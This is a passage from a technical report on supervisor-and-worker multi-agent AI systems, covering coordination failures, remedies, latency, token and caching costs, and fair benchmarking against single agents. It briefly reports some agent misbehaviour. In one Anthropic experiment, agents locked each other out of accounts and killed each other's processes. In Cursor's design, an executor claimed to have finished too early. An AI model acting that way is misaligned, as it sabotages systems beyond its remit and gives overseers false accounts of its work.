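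Devins that manage other Devins needed more work than Cognition expected. The manager gave overly detailed instructions for code it did not know well, and it assumed that its workers knew what it knew. Workers did not pass on discoveries that mattered to other workers. In 2025, Yan expected agents to learn to share context as a by-product of communicating better with people. By 2026, Cognition had worked on each of these problems separately and was still working on them. Yan calls networks of agents that negotiate freely "mostly a distraction".

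### Changes that work alone and fail together

Programming is a good place to measure such conflicts because tests can show whether two changes work together. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, describe a program that looks up prices in a database. One agent speeds up lookups by keeping a copy of each price in memory, and has the existing update function delete the copy whenever a price changes. Another agent adds a function that changes many prices at once and writes directly to the database. Each change works alone, but with both in place, the new function can lower a price from 100 to 80 in the database while the program still returns 100. The software that combines the changes reports no conflict.

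To reproduce this, the researchers had an agent write code that called functions from Django, a web framework, while a parallel change altered those functions. The combined code failed in 97% of 108 runs. When the agent first received a short, accurate message about the finished parallel change, 82% of the runs succeeded. The researchers also had agents redo 417 pairs of real changes from Django's history in parallel. Only one of 834 runs failed because of the combination, probably because human reviewers had already made the recorded changes compatible. The 97% therefore applies only to parts that depend on each other. The thermostat company can use its old cases to find out how many parts do.

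### A supervisor against uncoordinated agents

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares a supervisor with other arrangements on pairs of requests that touch the same code. In the conflicting pairs, both requests change the same lines. For example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization and another wants an option for descending order. In the interlocking pairs, the two pieces of code must match on some detail, such as a function name. A run succeeds only if the final code satisfies both requests. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.8.

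| Arrangement | Conflicting (50 pairs) | Interlocking (35 pairs) | Tokens on conflicting pairs, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Supervisor with two workers | 58% | 77% | 1.58 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two parallel agents that know both requests and can exchange messages | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |
| Two parallel agents that can exchange messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
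| Two parallel agents unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |

The supervisor did far better than uncoordinated agents but not better than a single agent. With Opus 4.8, it scored slightly lower than the single agent, which could be chance, but the gap was clearer in six set-ups with weaker, open models. In those set-ups, the single agent averaged 60% on conflicting pairs and 72% on interlocking ones, compared with 46% and 59% for the supervisor. The supervisor's reported token use was about a third lower on the conflicting pairs. The supervisor could choose whether to run its workers in parallel, so the results do not show how well it coordinates workers that run at the same time.

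The uncoordinated agents were usually competent. In 58% of the failures on conflicting pairs, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of combining the two passed both. Messages helped little because agents read them too late. Agents left about a third of the messages unread and read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit. Even when agents on conflicting pairs had agreed on a concrete design, 61% of runs ended with incompatible edits to the same lines. When each agent knew the other's request, they usually named one of them as the owner of the disputed code. Runs with a named owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% without one.

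### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor's web browser came from a series of designs that failed in different ways. Its first multi-agent design had no supervisor. Agents of equal status claimed tasks in a shared file, and a lock stopped two of them from taking the same one (Lin, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). The agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, so 20 agents got only as much done as two or three. When Cursor replaced the locks with a simpler method, the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes what Cursor tried next.

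| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| A planner, then an executor that directs workers, then a judge | The system waited for its slowest worker and could not easily change the plan midway |
| One executor that plans, assigns, reviews and merges | It paused at random, did the work itself and claimed to have finished too early |
| Planners that can appoint subplanners, and workers with their own copies of the code | It ran for a week with a small, steady rate of errors |

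In Cursor's final design, planners write no code, and each worker returns a report with its concerns and any departures from the task. Cursor removed an agent that merged everyone's work because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. It also stopped requiring every change to be correct, since one small mistake could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. Tolerating temporary errors suits software that an agent can repair before release, but not refunds at a support company.

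Planners alone did not prevent conflicts. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026), Lin reported that two planners sometimes unknowingly built the same component in different ways, a failure Cursor calls "split-brain design". Others knew about each other and kept undoing each other's changes. Cursor now requires planners to make design decisions themselves instead of leaving them to workers, and to ensure that no two branches of the plan decide the same question. Agents record decisions in shared documents that the code refers to. When two workers edit the same lines, a neutral agent resolves the conflict, because workers tended to overwrite the other's change or abandon their own.

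Cursor tested the old and new systems by having each rebuild SQLite, a database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no internet access and never saw the tests. With Grok 4.5 in every role, the old system produced 54 software packages, including three for the same database language, and more than 70,000 editing conflicts before Cursor paused it. The new system produced nine packages and fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Across four combinations of models, the new system answered 73% to 85% of the test queries correctly after four hours, and the old one 11% to 77%. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one produced 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

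Both systems had planners and workers, so the improvement came from how those agents coordinated. Cursor changed many things at once, and the comparison does not show which mattered most. It also did not include a single agent, so it is not evidence that planners and workers do better than one.

### Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents

Most of the experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) have no supervisor. The exception is one version of a software project in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, using a discussion forum and a shared code repository. In one version, the instructions told agents to form teams. In another, they specified the types of team, such as programmers and play testers. In the third, they named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments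 from it.

The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. Anthropic averages its coordination measures over the three versions, so they do not show whether the chief executive reduced conflicts. The lack of an obvious improvement is weak evidence that naming a leader is not enough. Anthropic says the agents had no taste for what makes a good game. A leader based on the same model would presumably lack it too.

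Results varied more between models than between instructions. Agents propose changes to shared code in pull requests, which take effect only when someone merges them. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but these models closed few of them. Many conflicted with other changes, and the agents abandoned them. The three newer models had fewer conflicts and merged most of their pull requests. Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview did so mainly because each agent kept to its own files and barely worked with the others. Only Sonnet 5 agents also regularly worked on the same files as one another.

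In a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, 45 agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new, but it was not a supervisor because it did not assign any work. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents that each searched an assigned part found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's flaws were outside the assigned parts. Within those parts, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token, and only 12 flaws were found by both. Uncoordinated agents can work well on bug hunting because a flaw missed by one agent doesn't invalidate what another finds.

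In another test, as in the clash between refund and repair, each agent had facts that the others needed. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all knew favored the worse option, and the facts that pointed to the better one were each known to only one agent. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups based on the other models only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. A supervisor could have all the facts too, but only if its workers report facts that nobody asked them for.

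Anthropic also told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. They locked each other out of accounts and ran scripts that kept killing the others' processes. Mythos 5 agents ended the fight with a truce in 98% of their 120 runs, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the fight ended by force or not at all. Nobody had the authority to choose a language. A supervisor that gives every worker its goal can prevent such conflicts, as long as the goals don't contradict each other.

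In one test, a single agent had a role closer to a supervisor's. It chose between options, such as two routes, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As that rate increased, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The test measures how well an agent detects false reports and doesn't show whether it can reconcile true ones.

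Copies of one model often make the same choice. In an early run of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. Identical workers with the same facts may therefore agree on a style more often than Yan's example suggests. The billing and device workers disagree because they have different facts and tools, so using the same model for both would not remove the conflict.

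### The remedies and what they cost

There are five main ways to keep workers' choices compatible.

| Remedy | In the thermostat case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent acts and the others only read | The device worker diagnoses the fault, and the supervisor books the repair or pays the refund | Actions cannot run in parallel |
| Decisions fixed before work starts | Every brief says "repair, no refund" | The supervisor may decide without the necessary facts |
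| A shared record | All workers read and update one case file | Workers may read it too late or repeat each other's work |
| Separate copies, merged later | Each worker drafts its actions without carrying them out | Someone has to reconcile the drafts |
| Workers run one after another | The billing worker starts once the device worker has reported | The customer waits longer, and the second worker may undo the first one's work |

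Telling parallel workers the exact change before they start works much better than warning them about a possible conflict. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, had one agent rename an invoice field from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in cents, while another wrote code that added up the amounts. With Claude Opus 4.8, the combined program was wrong in all 15 runs without coordination and in all 15 runs where the second agent received only a vague warning that a teammate might be editing a file. When a planner described the exact change in advance and merged the rename first, all 15 runs succeeded. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the same approach succeeded in three of five runs.

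The test does not separate the effect of the description from that of the merge order. Muku also listed by hand which parts depended on each other, and finding those dependencies is often the hard part. Cursor's early planner had a related weakness because it fixed the plan before workers discovered new problems. The thermostat company can set general rules in advance, such as that the billing worker corrects wrong charges but never decides what to do with a faulty device. It can't decide whether to repair or refund this thermostat until someone has read the logs.

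A shared record of decisions can keep agents from repeating mistakes. In another of Muku's tests, agents that could see a decision recorded in an earlier session never repeated the mistake it concerned, while agents without the record always did. Cursor gives every new agent a guide of limited length that the agents write themselves. But a record has to explain the reasons for a choice. In Mediratta and colleagues' runs, giving the second agent the history of the first one's edits raised the share of handoffs in which it overwrote them from 15% to 30%. The agents often compared the edits with their own request and treated them as failed attempts. This is some evidence against Yan's advice to share full records, although an edit history contains less of an agent's reasoning than a full record does.

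Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns warns that agents with a shared record can also keep responding to each other's entries without ever converging on a result. It recommends a fixed stopping rule, such as a time limit. A support company's software can enforce the most important part of the record by allowing only one remedy per device, so it rejects a refund once someone has booked a repair. This avoids the trouble Cursor had with locks, because the agents don't have to remember to release anything.

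Groth's *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (2026) describes a business run by one developer, in which orchestrators give each feature or bug to one agent with its own copy of the code, to be merged later. A fresh agent reviews the result. One of the apps received 2,028 commits (saved changes) in two weeks, more than in the previous five years, but the number of commits is a poor measure of progress. Cursor's failing SQLite run made about 70 times as many commits as the successful one in the same period.

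Separate copies postpone conflicts until the merge, as Escriva points out in *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*. Merging recovered little in a test by Mediratta and colleagues. When parallel agents were unaware of each other, applying both sets of edits satisfied both conflicting requests in 10% of cases. Git, the standard tool for combining code, raised this to 14%, and a model that resolved the remaining conflicts raised it to 16%. Escriva also notes that merge tools like Git suit code because programmers write it in lines and mostly make local edits. A refund and a repair booking have no lines to merge, so the workers would have to submit drafts for the supervisor to choose between.

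**Running workers one after another** lets the second agent see what the first one did. In the test with Opus 4.8, this recovered most of the loss for almost the same number of tokens as parallel work. But the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23% of the handoffs on conflicting pairs. Both requests succeeded in 26% of the runs where this happened, compared with 55% of the others. Giving each agent a second turn raised token use to 1.88 times the single agent's without improving the result. If the thermostat company uses this method, the second worker's brief should list what the first worker has promised the customer and say that the second must not change those promises.

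The thermostat company's current design already follows Cognition's rule that only one agent acts. The device worker may not promise any remedy, and the supervisor chooses one after reading the diagnosis. The rule slows customer support only a little because a case needs few actions, and most of the time goes into lookups, which can still run in parallel. It slows a large software project much more because writing the code is most of the work.

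The rule covers only one conversation. If the customer also phones the company and an employee promises a refund, the supervisor may have no record of it and book a repair as well. The software should check for an existing remedy before every refund or booking, no matter who requests it.

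## Estimating time and token cost

Every brief, report and check in the thermostat company's design is a model output the company pays for, and some of them also keep the customer waiting. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) points out that cost adds up over all agents, while time depends only on the longest chain of steps that must run one after another, so the two need separate estimates.

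### The time formula

For a supervisor whose workers run at the same time, the elapsed time is

T = P + Σᵣ (Wᵣ + Cᵣ).

P is the time the supervisor takes to plan and write the briefs, Wᵣ is the time the slowest worker takes in round r, and Cᵣ is the time the supervisor takes to combine that round's reports. Suppose each tool call takes 8 seconds, including the model output that requests it, planning takes 10 seconds, and combining takes 12. The thermostat case with the company's original three workers then looks like this.

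| Case | Calculation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One agent makes 12 calls | 12 × 8 | 96 |
| Three workers make four calls each | 10 + 32 + 12 | 54 |
| One of the workers needs 70 seconds | 10 + 70 + 12 | 92 |
| One worker repeats its part | 10 + 32 + 12 + 32 + 12 | 98 |

The figures don't include the single agent's reply or the workers' reports. Adding 12 seconds for the reply and 8 for each report brings the first two rows to 108 and 62 seconds.

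A single slow worker or rejected report eliminates nearly all of the advantage. If a check rejects 15% of reports, as in the earlier example, at least one of three reports is rejected in 39% of cases, and the average time rises from 54 seconds to about 71.

A single agent can also save time by requesting several lookups in one output. If it groups its 12 calls into four outputs of three, and each group takes no longer than a single call, it finishes in 32 seconds. This works only for calls that don't need each other's results, but parallel workers have the same restriction.

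The company's current design gains little speed. The supervisor makes the eight order and billing calls itself, which takes 64 seconds, and the device worker needs 32. The case takes 10 + 64 + 12 = 86 seconds if the supervisor can keep working while the worker runs, and 118 seconds if it has to wait for the worker's report. The company would have to justify this worker by its effect on errors.

### Measured times

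How much parallel work can save depends on how much of the task can run in parallel. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the largest possible speedup with s workers when a share p of the work can run at the same time:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

With five workers, the maximum speedup is 3.6 times when 90% of the work can be done in parallel, 1.7 times when 50% can, and 1.2 times when 20% can. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues tested this limit in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), using teams of up to five agents that had to write 20 small pieces of code. The tasks differed in how many pieces depended on earlier ones, and the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

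Teams whose assignments the researchers fixed in advance were a median of 1.36 times as fast as one agent. Teams that divided the work among themselves were slower, at a median of 0.88 times the speed of one agent. On tasks where most steps had to be done in order, teams with fixed assignments were on average 1.13 times as fast as one agent and used 5.83 times as many tokens. A team with a real supervisor would probably do somewhat worse, because a model would have to plan the assignments.

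Yuan and colleagues compared parallel and one-at-a-time delegation on competition mathematics. Their supervisor could make up to four calls at once, in at most 12 rounds, but parallel delegation cut the time per question by only 20%, from 660 seconds to 529. It also used 18% more tokens. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 82.3%, which they attribute to comparing independent attempts.

Larger gains appear when the single agent is slow with its tools. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a small Qwen3 model that used tools directly took 24.8 seconds per question on average. With a supervisor that sent the tool work to sub-agents, the average was 8.5 seconds. On GAIA, the times were 52.8 and 14.9 seconds, but on competition mathematics the supervisor was a second slower.

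The supervisor can be the slowest part of the system. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a supervisor system that answers questions about a mine's performance. Four sample questions took 70 to 130 seconds each, with a median of 90. The tools returned results within seconds, and the supervisor spent most of the time writing the final answer. A shorter answer would therefore have reduced the wait, while adding workers or making them faster would have had little effect.

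Oracle measured how much time and how many tokens a supervisor adds when the steps are already known. It put the same question about a user guide to two versions of an assistant that shared a document search. The supervisor version made three model calls and used 2,000 tokens. It took about 7 seconds (7.8 by the software's own display), including 4 for the search. The other version, a fixed workflow, ran the search and extracted the answer without a separate model call. It took about 4 seconds, and the software reported no model tokens. Oracle stresses that this was a small test with one simple question. The supervisor also had no workers, so the extra three seconds came from letting a model decide the steps, which also adds time for a single agent.

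Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems often take longer than a single agent, even though their agents work in parallel, because they do much more computation. It considers thoroughness their main benefit. The extra computation also increases the token cost.

### Why token estimates disagree

In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. But in the clinical workload study, the single agent used 65 times as many tokens as the orchestrator and its workers on the largest batches. Both can be right because dividing the work reduces one kind of token use and increases others.

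The saving comes from rereading, since an agent goes over its whole context again for every output. Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, show that this makes total input grow with the square of the number of calls. If an agent makes k calls and each result has m tokens, the agent rereads

m × k(k − 1)/2

tokens before it finishes, in addition to reading each result once. With results of 5,000 tokens, 12 calls mean rereading 330,000 tokens. Three workers with four calls each reread only 30,000 tokens apiece, or 90,000 in total. At 2,000 tokens per result, the totals are 132,000 and 36,000.

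A supervisor system also uses extra tokens because each worker needs its own instructions, the agents write briefs and reports that a single agent wouldn't, and workers often explore more. The table adds these up, assuming 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions per agent, 500 per brief or report, and 5,000 per tool result. It includes the single agent's reply, the workers' reports and two supervisor outputs.

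| Input tokens | One agent, 12 calls | Three workers, 4 calls each | Three workers, 8 calls each | Five workers, 10 calls each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool results | 390,000 | 150,000 | 540,000 | 1,375,000 |
| Instructions | 130,000 | 170,000 | 290,000 | 570,000 |
| Briefs and reports | 0 | 10,500 | 16,500 | 32,500 |
| Total | 520,000 | 330,500 | 846,500 | 1,977,500 |
| Relative to one agent | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

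The supervisor design uses over a third fewer tokens than the single agent when its workers make the same 12 calls, but 63% more when each worker makes twice as many. A larger team that investigates more widely reaches Anthropic's range. The clinical study shows an extreme saving because its tasks were separate and a single agent had to carry up to eighty of them in one record. Anthropic's research agents are closer to the last column. Kim and colleagues' supervisor systems also did far more work per task, taking 27.7 turns where a single agent took 7.2.

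Multi-agent systems vary widely in token use, even on the same questions. When Lin and colleagues tested SupervisorAgent on GAIA, they also measured the token use of several existing systems. The single agent used about 120,000 tokens per question and solved 40%. The multi-agent systems used between 111,000 and 528,000, and the one that solved the most (60%) used 128,000. These systems have different tools, and a tool that returns a short, processed result saves tokens in any design.

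### How reusing stored input changes the price

Token counts can point in the wrong direction on cost because rereading is cheap. Providers can store the computation for the beginning of an input and reuse it when the next input starts with exactly the same text, which they call prompt caching. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs a tenth. On Claude Opus 5.5 reading costs a twentieth, and on Claude Fable 5.1 a fortieth. Ali and colleagues express the average price of an input token as

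effective price = p × (1 − h(1 − κ)),

where p is the normal price, h is the share of input that comes from the cache, and κ is the cached price as a share of the normal one. The formula leaves out the surcharge for storing.

In the example, the single agent gets 87% of its input from the cache because it keeps extending one record. The supervisor and its three workers, which make four calls each, get only 68% because each of the four agents starts with text the cache does not yet hold. Including the surcharge for storing text in the cache, the single agent's input costs as much as 132,500 tokens at the normal price, and the supervisor design's costs as much as 153,000. The supervisor design's input therefore costs 16% more, even though it contains 36% fewer tokens. At Claude Fable 5.1's lower price for cached text, it costs 38% more. Output tokens, which cost five times as much as input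 tokens on Anthropic's current models, add to the difference because the supervisor design writes 17 outputs and the single agent writes 13.

Workers can share a cache if their inputs begin with the same text. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) identifies every sub-agent's rereading of shared documents as the main recurring cost of its system and proposes caching as the remedy. In the example, if the three workers' inputs began with the same 10,000 tokens, caching would reduce the supervisor design's input cost to about that of the single agent. Sharing a cache is hard when workers have separate tool lists. In Ali and colleagues' system, the tool descriptions come first, so workers with different tools would share no cached text.

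Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured the effect of caching on more than 500 web-research sessions with 10,000-token instructions. Caching cut the cost by about 80% with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 46% with GPT-4o and by 41% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The time until the first word of a response fell by 6% to 31%, depending on the model. *Silent and Costly* (2026), a study of agents that use caching incorrectly, mentions a much larger cut in this time, of up to 80%. With GPT-4o, caching everything, including tool results that no later session would reuse, made responses start 9% later than with no caching.

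Small changes are expensive because the stored text has to match exactly. A timestamp at the start of the instructions makes everything after it count as new. Changing the tool list has the same effect, which is a problem for the earlier proposal to offer the thermostat company's single agent only the tools for the part of the case it is working on. Keeping the full list and rejecting the wrong calls in code avoids this. Replacing a part's tool results with a short note is cheap if the software does it as soon as the part is finished, because nothing follows the replaced text yet. If the software waits until the end of the case, the company pays full price again for everything after the first deleted result.

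The mining system ran without caching. Its supervisor read the same 16,200 tokens at the start of every question, which cost about $0.049 each time. Caching would reduce this to $0.005, a saving of about $0.044 on a sample question that cost $0.28 in total. The saving depends on the next question arriving before the provider deletes the stored text, which is more likely at a busy support service than at a mine.

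### Measured cost

Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) included the prices of cached tokens when they measured cost in *Same Context, Different Agents*. They ran seven models on 1,514 questions about business and research data spread over files, databases, documents and the web. Each model worked either as a single agent or as a planner with specialist workers and a verifier. They sorted the models by how they behaved as single agents.

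| Behavior as a single agent | Models | Cost with a planner and workers | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the data before answering | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | 1.7 times | −5 points |
| Often answers without looking | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | 4.0 times | +23 points |
| Looks, then gives up | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | 2.3 times | +2 points |

Spending more does not fully explain the largest gain. Sourati and colleagues also forced a single GPT-5.5 agent to use a tool before answering, or to make as many calls as the team did. Neither requirement closed more than 37% of the gap, because the agent ran one action and then repeated the answer it had already given. The workers helped because they had to return evidence to a planner that asked for it. With the models that already checked the data, the company would pay 70% more for slightly worse answers.

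Better handling of the context can cut both time and cost. Ali and colleagues, who work at the software company Writer, replaced their older agent software with a new version that included caching and shorter records, and kept the tasks and models the same. Average cost per task fell from $0.21 to $0.12 and median time from 48 to 27 seconds. The quality score moved from 0.78 to 0.81 on 22 tasks, which they treat as no change. With the old software, switching from the most expensive of the six models to the cheapest would have saved less, 36%. Writer sells the new software, and a company whose current software is already efficient should expect smaller savings. The new version could also start sub-agents, but did so reliably only with the two strongest models.

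Shortening the record an agent works from doesn't always lower the cost. Sourati and colleagues tested an agent that rewrote a summary of its work after every step. Its inputs stayed small, but it wrote 2.3 to 3.5 times as many output tokens and cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

### Smaller models for workers

At Anthropic's prices, Claude Haiku 4.5 costs half as much per token as Claude Sonnet 5.5. In the example with cached input, the input for each case would cost about 27 cents with one Sonnet agent, about 17 cents with a Sonnet supervisor and three Haiku workers, and 13 cents with one Haiku agent. Using a smaller model for the workers therefore saves money only if the company needs the stronger model for some of the work.

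Whether a system with inexpensive workers stays accurate depends on its supervisor. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as supervisors on 400 tasks, with workers drawn from a pool of six inexpensive models. The supervisors could not use tools. With GPT-5.4 as supervisor, the system averaged 50.5 points, while the best of the inexpensive models scored 24.4 alone. Gao and colleagues did not test GPT-5.4 alone, so the result does not show that a supervisor with inexpensive workers matches one strong agent.

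Using a smaller model as the supervisor can raise the total cost. *SwarmBench* found that Qwen3-30B often cost more as a supervisor than the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and did worse, because weak supervisors needed more rounds and repeated work. Yuan and colleagues got good results from a supervisor with only 4 billion parameters that directed larger workers, but they had trained it for the job. Their system averaged 70.5% on eight tests, compared with 66.9% for the best single model when its answers were chosen by a vote over eight attempts. In a small experiment by Kim and colleagues, the stronger model was also more useful as a worker than as the supervisor. The thermostat company could try a small model for the device worker, which mostly searches logs, and compare its reports with the larger model's on the same old cases.

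The company can also limit how much each agent reasons. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, long reasoning by the supervisor added only 0.6 seconds per question, because the supervisor then sent out fewer tasks. Long reasoning by the workers added 6.1 seconds, because it did not reduce the number of tasks.

### Limits on rounds and workers

Some runs continue long after the model has found the answer. In one of Sourati and colleagues' runs with the constantly rewritten summary, GPT-5.5 had the right answer by its ninth call, then spent about 300 more actions verifying it. A limit of, say, 20 calls would have removed most of this waste without changing the answer. On one set of tasks, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs with this design reached 100 calls or more, and the cost was eight times as high.

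A limit that is too low stops slow runs that would have succeeded. In Yang and Shi's customer-service test, a third of the conversations ended when the supervisor system ran out of tokens. The company can set the limit from its own records, for example at the number of calls that covers 95% of correctly solved cases.

Running more workers at once does not reliably save more time. In *SwarmBench*, Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once but saved less time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash ran a moderate number and saved the most time. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the supervisor avoided waiting and repeated work.

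### Shortening the slowest path and stopping early

Shi and colleagues trained a supervisor to save time where it counts. It builds a plan for each question from a fixed set of steps, such as drafting three answers or revising one. During training, it loses reward for every second a plan takes, and each step receives a share of the penalty equal to

w = (duration of the longest path through the step) / (total duration).

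In the thermostat case with a 70-second device worker, the total time is 92 seconds, and the path through the billing worker takes 54 seconds. The device worker gets the full penalty and the billing worker gets 59% of it, because a faster billing worker would not have shortened the wait. Training also gives accuracy more weight whenever it falls below a set minimum.

On four tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge with GPT-4o mini, the system took 56% to 76% less time than MaAS, an earlier trained system, and was slightly more accurate. When Shi and colleagues used a plain penalty on total time, without the accuracy floor and the other parts of the method, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 5.3 points. A single model call that reasons step by step was still faster than the system, but less accurate. On the hardest mathematics questions, the single call scored 51.2% in 21 seconds and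 the system scored 53.3% in 28. The accuracy gap was larger on general knowledge, where the single call scored 56.8% in 6 seconds and the system scored 66.3% in 15.

The system also stops early if a small program, run after each step, estimates from the agreement among the answers so far that the remaining steps aren't worth running. This cut time by 14% to 17% and cost by 14% to 20%, and accuracy was 0.3 to 0.4 points higher. Stopping early is safe here because several agents answer the same question and their agreement is a sign of being right. The thermostat company's workers answer different questions, so the company can skip work only for other reasons. For example, it doesn't need to start the device worker if the order record shows that the customer has already returned the old thermostat.

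### Not waiting for the slowest worker

A parallel run takes longer whenever one worker is late. If each of the three original workers has a 10% chance of needing 70 seconds instead of 32, at least one is late in 27% of cases, and the average time rises from 54 seconds to 64. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest a remedy used in large computer systems, which is to run slow jobs twice and take whichever copy finishes first. Starting two copies of every worker at once would bring the average down to about 55 seconds but use twice as many worker tokens. Starting the second copy only after 40 seconds would save no time, because it would finish at 72 seconds, after the late original.

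Duplicate workers also help only if their delays are independent. If the device database is slow, both copies wait for it. Duplication must be limited to lookups, since two copies of a billing worker could pay a refund twice.

Sending the reply without the late part uses no extra tokens. The customer learns about the parcel and the charge after 54 seconds, and the wifi instructions follow when the device worker finishes. The first message might need correcting, for instance if the diagnosis shows that the old thermostat is beyond repair. The supervisor should therefore say that the diagnosis is still running and not promise a remedy for the device. If the software instead drops the late report and prompts the supervisor for a full answer, the supervisor may hallucinate the missing diagnosis.

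## Testing the system against a single agent

Most of the error rates in the thermostat company's estimates are guesses. To replace them with measurements, the company has to run the supervisor design and a single agent on the same cases. In such a test, the company could easily favor the supervisor by accident.

### How comparisons favor the supervisor

The supervisor system can often use more tokens than the single agent, as it did when Anthropic's research system beat a single agent. Developers also put more effort into tuning the system they are building than the single agent they compare it with, although tuning the single agent also helped in Xu and colleagues' software-repair experiments.

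Many studies also give the single agent only one attempt, while a team makes several. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies of multi-agent systems. A common baseline was one "greedy" answer, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. A stronger baseline is a vote, in which the same model answers several times with some randomness and the most common answer is used. The multi-agent system beat the greedy answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it did no better than the vote. Against votes and other budget-matched baselines, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average.

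One of the audited studies compared a single answer with a debate among five agents over 14 pairs of model and test. The single answer was right 67.0% of the time and the debate 71.5%, but a vote among the five agents' answers before they had talked to each other was right 74.7% of the time. The gain came from asking five times, and the discussion then lowered accuracy by about three points.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how discussion can do this. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability b. The share of right agents then falls whenever it is above

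a / (a + b).

If a is 30% and b is 10%, discussion lowers the accuracy of any team whose members are right more than 75% of the time before it. The model assumes that an agent's chance of switching doesn't depend on how many of the others agree with it, which is probably false.

A vote of five is also much cheaper than a debate among five. If K agents debate for T rounds and read each other's latest answers, they use as many tokens as

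KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts, where r is the share of one attempt's tokens that the model writes itself. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the debate costs as much as 20 attempts.

To avoid such mistakes, *PACE* lists six resources to record for both designs: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts, and calls to outside tools or checkers. No test can match all six, so the tester chooses which to match before seeing any results. Anyone who claims that the supervisor helps must compare it with a single agent that used at least as much of the matched resources. A single agent that used no more of them and did as well is enough to reject the claim.

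Much of this evidence comes from debates over exam questions. The thermostat company can't repeat an action such as a refund, but it can run the device diagnosis five times and accept the cause that comes up most often.

### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave every design the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning before it answers. They tested four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on two sets of questions that each require linking several facts. The single agent could use the whole budget in one pass, while each of five kinds of team divided the same budget among its members. In two of the team designs, a planner divided the question and an aggregator combined the results, an arrangement similar to a supervisor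 with workers.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Planner, workers in sequence | Planner, parallel workers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

These are averages over the four models and both sets of questions. With 100 tokens, no design could reason usefully. From 500 tokens upward the single agent had the highest average, although debate had nearly caught up at 10,000. The designs with a planner stayed about three to four points behind the single agent. There were exceptions, such as the harder questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, where debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%.

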